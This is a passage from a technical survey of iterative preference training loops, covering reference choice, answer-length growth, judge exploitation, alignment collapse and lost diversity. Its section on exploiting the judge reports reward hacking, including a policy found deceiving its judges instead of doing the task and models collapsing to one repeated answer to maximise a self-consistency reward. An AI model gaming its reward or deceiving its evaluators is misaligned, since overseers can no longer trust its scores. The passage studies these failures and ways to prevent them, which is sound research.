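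On Llama 3 8B, four rounds raised the average over six harder benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0, with most of the gain in the first round. None of these experiments tests convergence. The safety scores were still improving when training stopped, so we can't tell whether the loop would have settled or started to cycle.

### Setting the reference in a run

For a run of three or four rounds with a reliable judge, replacing the reference each round is a reasonable default. A moving reference did better in the direct comparisons in *BPO* and MPO, and collapse requires either many rounds or much longer steps than developers usually take. With noisy labels or a longer run, blending in earlier checkpoints is the better-supported choice. Keeping M0 as the reference makes most sense when the developer wants a firm limit on how far the model can drift and will accept less improvement in return.

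Whichever reference a developer chooses, tracking the distance from M0 as well as from the last reference is useful. The developer can estimate the distance from M0 by sampling answers from Mt and averaging each answer's log-probability under Mt minus its log-probability under M0. If that distance keeps growing while scores from a held-out judge improve little, a larger β, a lower learning rate or more of M0 in the reference will shorten the next step.

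Cycling needs a separate test because each model in a cycle beats the one before it. The held-out judge should also compare the newest checkpoint with those from two and three rounds back. If M3 beats M2 and M2 beats M1, but M1 beats M3 by more than sampling error, the checkpoints are cycling. For DPO, the simulations support trying a higher β or mixing in answers from a fixed source before changing the reference.

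## Answers that grow longer every round

Iterative training often makes a model's answers longer. In the self-rewarding experiment, answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. Some of the growth comes from the judge and some from the DPO loss, and the two causes need different remedies.

### How a small bias compounds

Dong and colleagues measured how strongly reward models favour longer answers. They had their SFT model write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts, then correlated the answers' rewards with their lengths. The average correlation was 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B.

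The loop trains on the best and worst answers, which exaggerates the effect of these small correlations. With eight answers per prompt, the highest and lowest scores are typically 2.8 standard deviations apart. If score and length are linearly related, the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one by about 0.17 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.06, and by 0.54 at 0.19. The model trained with UltraRM did write longer answers on Arena-Hard, averaging 745 (presumably tokens) against 656.

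The next round starts from the lengthened model. Suppose answers average 300 tokens, with a standard deviation of 80 and a bell-shaped distribution, and the judge's reward rises by 0.001 per token. At β = 0.1, the exact update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.01 × length), which raises the average by 0.01 × 80² = 64 tokens, to 364. If Mt is the reference and the spread grows in proportion to the average, the next two rounds add 94 and 149 tokens, raising the average to 458 and then 608, although the judge's bias stays the same. With M0 as a permanent reference, the average would stay at 364 after the first round.

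### The part that comes from the loss

DPO can lengthen answers even when the preference pairs contain little length bias. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8B model on a dialogue dataset whose chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. Length explained little of the variance in implicit reward on the dataset's answers, but 30 to 46% on the model's own answers. The model had extended the dataset's weak length bias to answers well beyond the lengths it was trained on.

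Answers grow longer partly because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, in good and bad answers alike. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the difference between their log-ratios in the DPO loss is 20 − 10 = 10. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, as if the model had learned the preference. With the lengths swapped, the same change raises the loss to 1.313.

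Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested this on a 13B Tülu 2 model. They used two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one with longer chosen answers and one with shorter ones. The model averaged 49.7 over five tests before training, 51.0 after DPO on the first set, and 40.6 after DPO on the second. They then changed the loss to use an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each answer, a method they call SamPO. This raised the second score to 49.7, so most of the damage came from the summing and not from the pairs themselves.

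On the full dataset, DPO lengthened the model's AlpacaEval answers from 262 tokens to 372. SamPO limited them to 339, and averaging over tokens limited them to 283. The loss therefore accounts for roughly a third to four fifths of the growth, depending on which correction is used to estimate it.

The sum over tokens explains the growth in length better than the account Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that long answers should dominate training because their probabilities are small, and the slope of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is larger when that probability is small. But training adjusts the model's weights, and a small probability also responds less to a change in the weights, which exactly cancels the larger slope.

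Some models' answers barely lengthen. Answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training, went from 421 tokens to 422 in Lu and colleagues' DPO run. But in 2026, preference training nearly doubled the length of answers from a newer model, the 70B Apertus.

### A penalty inside the loss

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds on OpenChat 3.5, a 7B model, with Starling-RM-34B as the judge. They count the first round as iteration 1. Their loss adds one term to DPO:

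$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}\right] + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

The bracketed term is the usual one, with Mt as the reference. |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and α, here 0.02, sets the strength of the penalty. The plus sign penalizes length because the new term already makes the loss small when the chosen answer is longer, so training on that pair changes the model less. Park and colleagues derive the same loss by subtracting α|y| from the reward in the RLHF problem.

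In this example, β is 0.1 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens, so the length term is 2 or −2. The judge would pick the chosen answer 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.

| Loss | Chosen answer | Starting weight | Bracket at the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | either length | 0.50 | +10 |
| With length term | 100 tokens longer | 0.12 | −10 |
| With length term | 100 tokens shorter | 0.88 | +30 |

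The penalty is severe enough that, at the exact minimum, the longer answer becomes less likely relative to the other even though the judge usually prefers it. Its relative likelihood would rise only if the judge preferred it more than 88% of the time.

The first round used ready-made answers from a public dataset and applied no penalty. Later rounds used the model's own answers. The win rates and lengths are from AlpacaEval 2, which measures length in characters.

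| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 | 72.0 |
| M1 (no penalty yet) | 29.4 | 30.5 | 2,058 | 73.7 |
| M2 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 1,938 | 66.4 |
| M3 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 65.8 |
| M3 with no penalty in any round | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 | not given |

The paper's text gives the unpenalised model's length-controlled win rate as 12%, but its results table lists 45.5%, compared with a raw win rate of 57.6%. The 12 is almost certainly the difference between the two rates in the table, in percentage points.

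The unpenalised answers were nearly three times as long as those of the baseline, GPT-4 Preview, and contained meaningless repetition. One reply to a question about why the moon is visible by day is a numbered list that wrongly describes a full moon as almost as luminous as the sun. Even so, the length-controlled win rate was far above M1's, so the problem would not have been visible from that score alone. The Arena-Hard score, which isn't adjusted for length, fell from 22.1 after one round of DPO to 18.1 after three rounds without a penalty. Three rounds with the penalty scored 20.7.

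The judge's preference for longer answers is visible even without further training. When Starling picked the best of eight answers from the final penalised model, the average length rose from 2,045 characters to 2,259, and with 64 answers it rose to 2,340. The length-controlled win rate also rose, to 58.7 and 61.6, so the longer picks were probably better in other ways too.

The penalty may have hurt the model's mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell by seven points in the first penalised round, as one would expect if the model had started to skip steps. But without GSM8K scores for the unpenalised run, the judge or the chat prompts could equally have caused the fall.

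### Choosing pairs by length

A developer can change which answers form the pairs without changing the loss. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes a rule with one setting, ρ. The chosen answer is the shortest one in the top fraction ρ of the score range, and the rejected answer is the longest one in the bottom fraction ρ. If scores run from 2 to 5 and ρ is 0.1, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.7, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 2.3.

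The table shows the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding under different rules.

| Selection rule | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, before the round | 34.9 | 34.6 | 1,967 |
| Scores only (ρ = 0) | 34.7 | 36.1 | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.8 | 32.0 | 1,806 |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 32.9 | 33.3 | 1,982 |

At ρ = 0.3, answers were an eighth shorter than with scores only, and the length-controlled win rate did not measurably fall. The plain filter did worse on both win rates, perhaps because it removes prompts that need a long answer. The right ρ also changes between runs. The meta-rewarding model needed ρ = 0.4 in its last round to bring its answers down to about 2,000 characters.

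A stricter approach is to count a comparison only if the two answers have similar lengths. *SERL* (2025), a self-judging reinforcement learning method, does this and also gives shorter winners a larger reward. This removes most of the length signal but discards useful comparisons, especially on prompts where a good answer needs much more space than a bad one.

### Penalising length in the reward

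Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from each answer's reward for every character it contained before ranking the answers. The average length of their final model's answers on Arena-Hard fell from 656 to 382, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.3 to 38.1. The penalty needs no change to the training code, and a developer can see its effect on the pairs before training.

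However, the Arena-Hard score dropped from 29.1 to 22.1. Dong and colleagues suspect that the test gives long answers higher scores, but answers to its harder prompts may also have needed some of the lost text. GSM8K fell from 80.7 to 78.8, a difference only slightly larger than sampling error.

### Changing how the loss counts tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues compared several losses on fixed UltraFeedback pairs. R-DPO is the loss with the length term. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference model. Their own method, LD-DPO, gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter answer and multiplies the log-probabilities of the longer answer's remaining tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. The table gives length-controlled win rates and lengths in tokens for Llama 3 8B.

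| Loss | Base, win rate | Base, tokens | Instruct, win rate | Instruct, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 167 | 38.3 | 326 |
| DPO | 12.6 | 235 | 40.2 | 393 |
| R-DPO | 12.2 | 155 | 41.1 | 318 |
| SimPO | 10.0 | 194 | 39.1 | 374 |
| SamPO | 14.6 | 200 | 40.8 | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8 | 144 | 44.0 | 308 |

LD-DPO performs best, but its paper tests ten values of its factor and reports only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO, so its lead is probably overstated. The results also come from single offline runs and can differ in iterative training.

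*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tuned five losses separately and ran each for several rounds on a 12B Mistral model. SimPO's scores rose quickly, but its answers became much longer than those from the other losses. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, which removes the loss's contribution to length but not the judge's.

AIPO itself changes the role of the reference. Write s for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under either the policy or the reference. The loss is

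$$L_{\text{AIPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\pi - (1+a)\,s_{\text{ref}}\,]\big) - b\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The first term is ordinary DPO when a = 0. The second, with weight b, is the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used. Shen, Wang and colleagues argue that a model's own answers are so similar that the judge often misranks them, and that DPO then overemphasizes the difference. A positive a (they tried 0.03 to 0.07) reduces the weight of a pair when the reference model assigns a lower probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so this also discourages length.

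The effect on any one pair is small. The model's own answers averaged a log-probability of about −0.27 per token, so a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer has an s_ref of about −27. With a = 0.05 and β = 0.1, its starting weight is 0.47, compared with 0.12 under the length penalty in the earlier example. Without the likelihood term, the exact minimum would be proportional to π_ref^(1+a) · e^(r/β), so each round also sharpens the model slightly towards answers it already favours.

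On Llama 3 8B, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers of 1,977 characters, while SPPO reached 38.8% with answers of 2,066. AIPO also scored higher than SPPO on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but its answers there were longer. AIPO trained on prompts that the model wrote, and the researchers picked the best round by Arena-Hard score, so the methods differ in more than their loss.

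For a loop with an outside judge, adding a length penalty to the reward or using the tier rule is the simplest first step, because both target the judge's bias and leave the loss unchanged. If answers still grow when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, the loss is the more likely cause, and SamPO or LD-DPO addresses it more directly.

### When longer answers are better

Extra length can carry content. In Liu, Bai and colleagues' experiments, LD-DPO did worse when it ignored the longer answer's extra tokens altogether, and the best factor for Llama 3 8B Instruct was 0.5. Correcting for length can also make answers too short. In Lu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, SimPO cut answers to an average of 15 tokens, and where the preferred answer offered to provide some links, the model just wrote "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's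 79% of the time, so a judge can miss excessive brevity too.

Reasoning is the clearest case for length, because a model may need the intermediate steps to reach the right answer. Recent work on reasoning models therefore penalises length only where the answer is correct. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a reward from Arora and Zanette that gives a wrong solution 0 and a correct one

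$$1 - a\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct solutions to the same problem. At a = 0.2, a correct solution of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. A hard problem that always needs a long solution incurs no extra penalty, and a short wrong answer never beats a long correct one.

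*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards brevity only on easy problems. Its models wrote much shorter solutions with almost the same accuracy, though the researchers chose the shortest checkpoints that lost no more than one point on validation problems. The result suggests that much of the text on easy problems was padding. A developer running a DPO loop with an answer checker could try the same idea by preferring a short correct solution over a long correct one when the model always solves a problem. Such problems otherwise produce no pairs.

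On questions with known answers, extra length is worth keeping if accuracy rises as answers grow, or if accuracy falls when a length penalty shortens them. Growth only on hard problems is a better sign than equal growth on all problems. For open-ended prompts, a held-out judge can compare the new and old checkpoints only on prompts where their answers differ in length by less than about 10%. If the new checkpoint wins clearly more than half of these comparisons, it has improved in some way besides length.

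### What to record each round

- **Chosen and rejected lengths.** Their averages are available before training, and a gap between them shows which way the round will push. The judge's correlation between score and length within each prompt shows whether it is the source, and is worth measuring again whenever the judge changes.
- **Generated lengths.** The new checkpoint should answer the same held-out prompts every round, with results split by type of prompt. The share of answers that hit the generation limit matters as well, since truncation can hide growth. AlpacaEval reports characters, while most losses and generation limits count tokens, so the log should state the unit.
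- **Raw and length-controlled scores.** The difference between them is often more informative than either. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the raw win rate started 5.3 points below the length-controlled one and finished 12.1 points above it without the penalty. With the penalty, the two finished within 0.2 points of each other.

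## Exploiting the judge

Besides overrating long answers, a judge may overrate confident claims, flattery or a familiar layout, and every round of training selects for whatever the judge overrates. The judge's scores can then keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when quality first improves and then declines as training continues.

### How selection picks out errors

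Suppose the quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of one point, and the judge's score is the quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of eight answers is on average 2.0 points above the mean in score but only 1.0 in quality. The judge's errors average zero across all answers, but it overrates the one it picks by an average of one point. It underrates the lowest-scoring answer by the same amount, so the average gap between the two is 4.0 points in score but only 2.0 in quality. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

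In this case the selected answers are still better than average. Problems start when a rare kind of answer gets a very high score it doesn't deserve. Suppose a model writes ordinary answers that deserve and score a 5, good answers that deserve and score a 7, and flawed answers that deserve a 2 but score a 9. Each round picks the highest-scoring of eight answers, and the next model reproduces the winners exactly.

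| Model | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| M1 | 5.1% | 87.1% | 7.7% | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| M2 | 0% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| M3 | 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The first round is a real improvement, and the flawed answers are still uncommon after it. But picking the best of eight for T rounds is equivalent to picking the best of 8^T answers from M0, so three rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 512. Real training copies the winners imperfectly, so it would take longer to go wrong.

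*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same pattern in reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks one by one. In a medical experiment, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a separate trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps. In a science experiment, the trusted score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%.

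### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Asking people to grade every checkpoint would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a fixed "gold" reward model. It labels the data for a proxy reward model, the policy trains against the proxy, and the gold score shows whether the answers really improved. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

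$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. Whatever their values, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used fixed preference pairs, three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human ones. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most 6.9B runs did best within the first quarter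 of one pass through the data. The 1B model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support the win rate rising and then falling more than they support the exact formula. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of DPO's implied rewards predicted the win rate among models of the same size, so a developer could not have found the peak from the training logs.

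Rafailov and colleagues explain this by the fact that preference pairs cover very few of the possible answers. Suppose people compare answers A and B twice and prefer each once, and nobody has rated answer C. If the reference model makes A and B equally likely, any policy that also makes them equally likely minimizes the DPO loss, even if it nearly always answers C. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved probability to sequences outside the data.

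Iteration should help with this problem, because a model that starts writing C will produce it in the next round, where a judge that rates C correctly can mark it down. But if the judge overrates C, fresh answers give the judge more chances to choose it.

Short loops don't always lead to reward hacking. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of it in iterative DPO with a reward model, since scores on GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA stayed roughly stable. That is reassuring about general ability, but those tests don't measure whether a model has learned to flatter or to pad its chat answers.

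### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A reward model trained on M0's answers may be unreliable on M3's. Developers can collect new preferences on the latest answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how best to do this over four rounds.

Their gold judge was a 7B reward model from AlpacaFarm, a simulation of human feedback. In each round, the policy, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold judge chose between them. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these choices. They then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. They measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps and repeated most configurations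 with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of combining the preference data, as long as the policy restarted from the SFT model each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed, but improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

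Pooling the preferences from all rounds gave the best reward model, with the clearest advantage at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did worse. A sample from all rounds, kept to the size of a single round's data, did only slightly better than the latest data alone. Pooling therefore seems to help mostly because it provides more data, up to four times as much by the last round, and less because the data comes from a variety of checkpoints. The compute needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the data.

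Restarting the policy from the SFT model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the latest weights overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved every round with the same preference sampling. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but it didn't catch up with restarting and couldn't recover the most badly overoptimised runs.

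This seems to contradict *RLHF Workflow*, where Dong and colleagues saw no loss from continuing. The results probably differ because of how hard each policy was optimized against its judge. Wolf and colleagues used a tiny reward model and let the policy drift extremely far, while Dong and colleagues' reward model was more than a hundred times as large. Continuing is reasonable while trusted scores are still rising. If a round lowers them, the next round should start from an earlier checkpoint, because better labels may not undo the damage.

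### Alignment collapse

Retraining brings a new problem, because the policy writes the answers from which its future judge learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this feedback for reinforcement learning. If the policy took its effect on the next reward model into account, its gradient would contain an extra term, which they call the parameter-steering term. Adding it is equivalent to training on the reward

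$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

r_φ is the current reward model, with parameters φ. I(x, y) is the shift in φ that training on this answer would cause, and ḡ is the direction in which changing φ raises the policy's average score fastest. The angle brackets mean an inner product, which is positive when the two point the same way. The extra term therefore estimates whether training the reward model on this answer would raise or lower the policy's later scores.

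Ordinary training omits this term. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model on these answers can reinforce its errors. Even when retraining corrects an error, the policy may have moved on to answers where the reward model is unreliable in some other way. They call this outcome alignment collapse.

Their fix, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), restores the missing term. The exact term favours any answer that would raise the judge's future scores, whether or not those scores are deserved. The practical version considers only the effect on the answer's own score. It subtracts a penalty equal to the amount by which the judge overrates the answer, multiplied by how easily training changes that answer's score and by a chosen strength. In the invented example above, the judge overrates flawed answers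 by 7. If the product of the two multipliers is 0.5, a flawed answer's score drops from 9 to 5.5, below the 7 of a good one.

This correction requires the true score, which developers don't have for every answer. A variant called lookahead estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, lookahead lowers it further, on the assumption that the answer is still overrated.

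In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote eight short answers to each of 500 prompts. A reward model picked one of the eight, and the Llama model learned to imitate it. Both models were updated after every four prompts. The trained models then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and Qwen3.5-9B compared their answers.

| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
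|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true scores | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is clear, but the "true" score was the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigned to the answer, so the correction may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to the starting model. The lookahead result is more relevant to practice but much weaker. It comes from one training run, and its one-sided p-value is 0.029, which a two-sided test would roughly double. These comparisons also don't include the untrained model, so they don't show that ordinary training had made the model worse.

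In simulations with small neural networks, a larger reward model largely prevented collapse. Keeping the latest 500 examples instead of one did not reliably help, but keeping the full history let ordinary training get close to the best possible result. The full-history result fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooled data work best, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The simulations suggest that retraining is risky when the reward model is too small or loses what it learned in earlier rounds.

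### What carries over to preference rounds

The policy shapes its future judge in the same way in a loop that retrains its reward model on Mt's answers and then uses it to rank Mt+1's, so the feedback doesn't depend on the policy-gradient loss. The Llama experiment is close to a preference round but has no rejected answers. A developer could apply the lookahead idea when forming pairs by scoring each candidate with both the old and new reward models and checking answers whose scores have changed a lot. Nobody has shown that this works with DPO.

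The analysis doesn't apply to loops with a frozen judge, such as SPPO and *RLHF Workflow*, where the policy can exploit the judge's errors but can't change them. It also doesn't directly cover self-judging.

### Training on the majority answer

On problems with a single final answer, a model can judge its own answers by solving each problem many times and treating the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 solutions per problem, and those that agreed with the majority earned a reward of 1.

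At first, accuracy on held-out contest problems rose about as fast as in training with the real answers, and it peaked at roughly double the starting level. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 hard problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of the accuracy that training with real answers eventually reached. Then accuracy collapsed, just as the model's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because the model's answers always match each other.

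Other papers describe similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model rewarded for matching its own majority answer sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that long training with this reward held up for only one of the models tested, a small one specialised in mathematics. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

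Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse by taking majority answers from the starting model once and keeping them fixed as labels. Accuracy was about as high as with constantly updated labels, and training stayed stable. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse, at least for three passes through them. In iterative preference optimization, labels stay the same within a round and change between rounds. A loop that recomputes them from each new checkpoint should therefore deteriorate more slowly than one that updates them constantly, but the incentive is the same. Keeping M0's labels removes the feedback but also preserves M0's mistakes. Later methods filter out doubtful labels or intervene when correct answers disappear from the vote, but according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), their reward still depends on the model's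 own answers.

### Comparing the defences

**Fresh human labels** are the only one of these defences that brings in new information about what people want. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model, each trained with recent ratings from annotators and retrained reward models. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use of the product. The exception, version 12, beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' prompts according to the reward model, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two prompt sets as a warning and keeps the reward model's win rate below 65%. That threshold rests largely on one failure, and engagement is an imperfect measure of quality. People also have biases that new labels don't remove. *Iterative Finetuning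 is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) warns that if users favour a trait such as sycophancy, repeated preference training could keep strengthening it.

**Several judges** help to the extent that their errors differ. In this section's first example, averaging four judges with independent errors would reduce the overrating of the best of eight answers from 1.0 point to 0.3. If the correlation between any two judges' errors were 0.5, the overrating would still be 0.7. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this defence for training with a fixed set of preferences. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated experiment, averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, averaging them or taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooled data, but every model must then score every answer.

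Using a stronger judge does not always prevent exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 120B gold judge, then trained policies against them with GRPO. Larger judges delayed the hacking, but every policy trained with a judge that scored answers directly eventually exploited it, even with a KL penalty. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the gold judge also rated highly. When the researchers read the answers of one such policy, they found it was deceiving the judges instead of doing the task. It also won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1. Judges from different companies can therefore share errors, so a high score from a held-out judge is more convincing when people have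 also read a sample of the answers.

**Retraining on pooled data** has the best direct evidence for loops, from Wolf and colleagues' experiment and the alignment-collapse simulations, but that evidence comes from small models with a simulated source of truth. The method also needs trusted labels in every round, because a reward model retrained on its own rankings learns nothing new.

**Rewards that a program can check** leave the least to exploit, but they exist only for some tasks and cover only what the program tests. Rubrics offer much less protection because a judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and a poor answer can meet them all. Rewarding the majority answer doesn't check whether it is correct.

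For mathematics or code, a checker is the best starting point. For open-ended prompts, a limited budget for human labels is best spent comparing the latest checkpoint's highest-scoring answers with ordinary ones, because the judge is most likely to have overrated the highest-scoring answers. Developers can then retrain the reward model on the old and new labels together. Adding a second judge of a different kind costs less than human labelling, and the prompts on which the two judges disagree most are good candidates for human review.

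## Lost diversity, forgotten skills and other drift

A judge compares answers to one prompt at a time, so it can't detect when the model's answers grow more alike, when a good answer becomes less likely, or when the model forgets something the training prompts don't cover. The judge's scores can rise while any of this happens.

### Fewer different answers

A policy's entropy is the average of −log π over its own answers. It is high when many answers are about equally likely and zero when the model always gives the same one. A more direct way to measure diversity is to sample, say, 50 answers to a prompt and count the distinct ones. Long answers rarely match exactly, so researchers instead count the distinct word sequences in them, or turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and average the distances between the vectors.

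Pass@k is the share of problems with a known answer that the model solves in at least one of k tries. If a model solves each of two problems 40% of the time, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@16 is over 99.9%. If training then makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 falls to 50%.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), a different group from the Wu and colleagues who introduced SPPO, looked for this kind of exchange in *Progress or Regress?*. They fine-tuned three models on the training solutions for each of four tests, then ran several more rounds of training, using an answer checker to mark 50 sampled answers per problem. Some runs trained the model to imitate the correct answers, some used DPO, and some alternated between the two. The table gives first-try accuracy for iterative DPO, from M0 (the fine-tuned model, which the paper calls M1) to the best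 round. CSQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense, and MBPP asks for short Python programs.

| Model | CSQA | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.4 → 73.4 | 41.6 → 48.5 | 5.9 → 6.6 | 19.0 → 23.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.4 → 79.9 | 61.8 → 71.0 | 11.6 → 15.3 | 35.2 → 37.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 → 79.0 | 66.4 → 71.0 | 15.3 → 15.7 | 44.2 → 46.4 |

Choosing the best round by its test score slightly overstates these gains, but most of those on CSQA and GSM8K are too large to be noise. Meanwhile, Mistral's answers became more similar in wording, meaning and the equations they used. This happened among both correct and incorrect answers, so it wasn't only a result of the model making fewer mistakes.

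Wu and colleagues then took the problems that M0 had missed and a later Mistral model had solved, and gave M0 up to 64 tries at each. M0 solved nearly all of them, so the rounds had mostly taught the model to pick answers it could already write. This result means little on CSQA, where 64 random guesses among five options would almost always include the right one, but the other three tests are harder to pass by luck.

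They also trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on the algebra problems in MATH. Iterative DPO raised overall accuracy, while the two methods that included imitation lowered it. The gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened with all three, and they conclude that DPO's gain came at the expense of hard problems. Their measure doesn't establish that, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest problems. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on easy problems and from 15% to 16% on hard ones, the measure would rise from 75% to 77% even though the model had improved on both. Llama 2 70B, trained by alternating imitation and DPO, improved on the new problems too, but its answers also became less varied.

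In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) ran six rounds of DPO on Mistral 7B, with the likelihood term from Pang and colleagues' reasoning work. First-try accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 on MATH, while pass@50 stayed about level. Diversity kept falling despite the likelihood term, and it fell further when the model wrote 50 solutions per problem than when it wrote 10.

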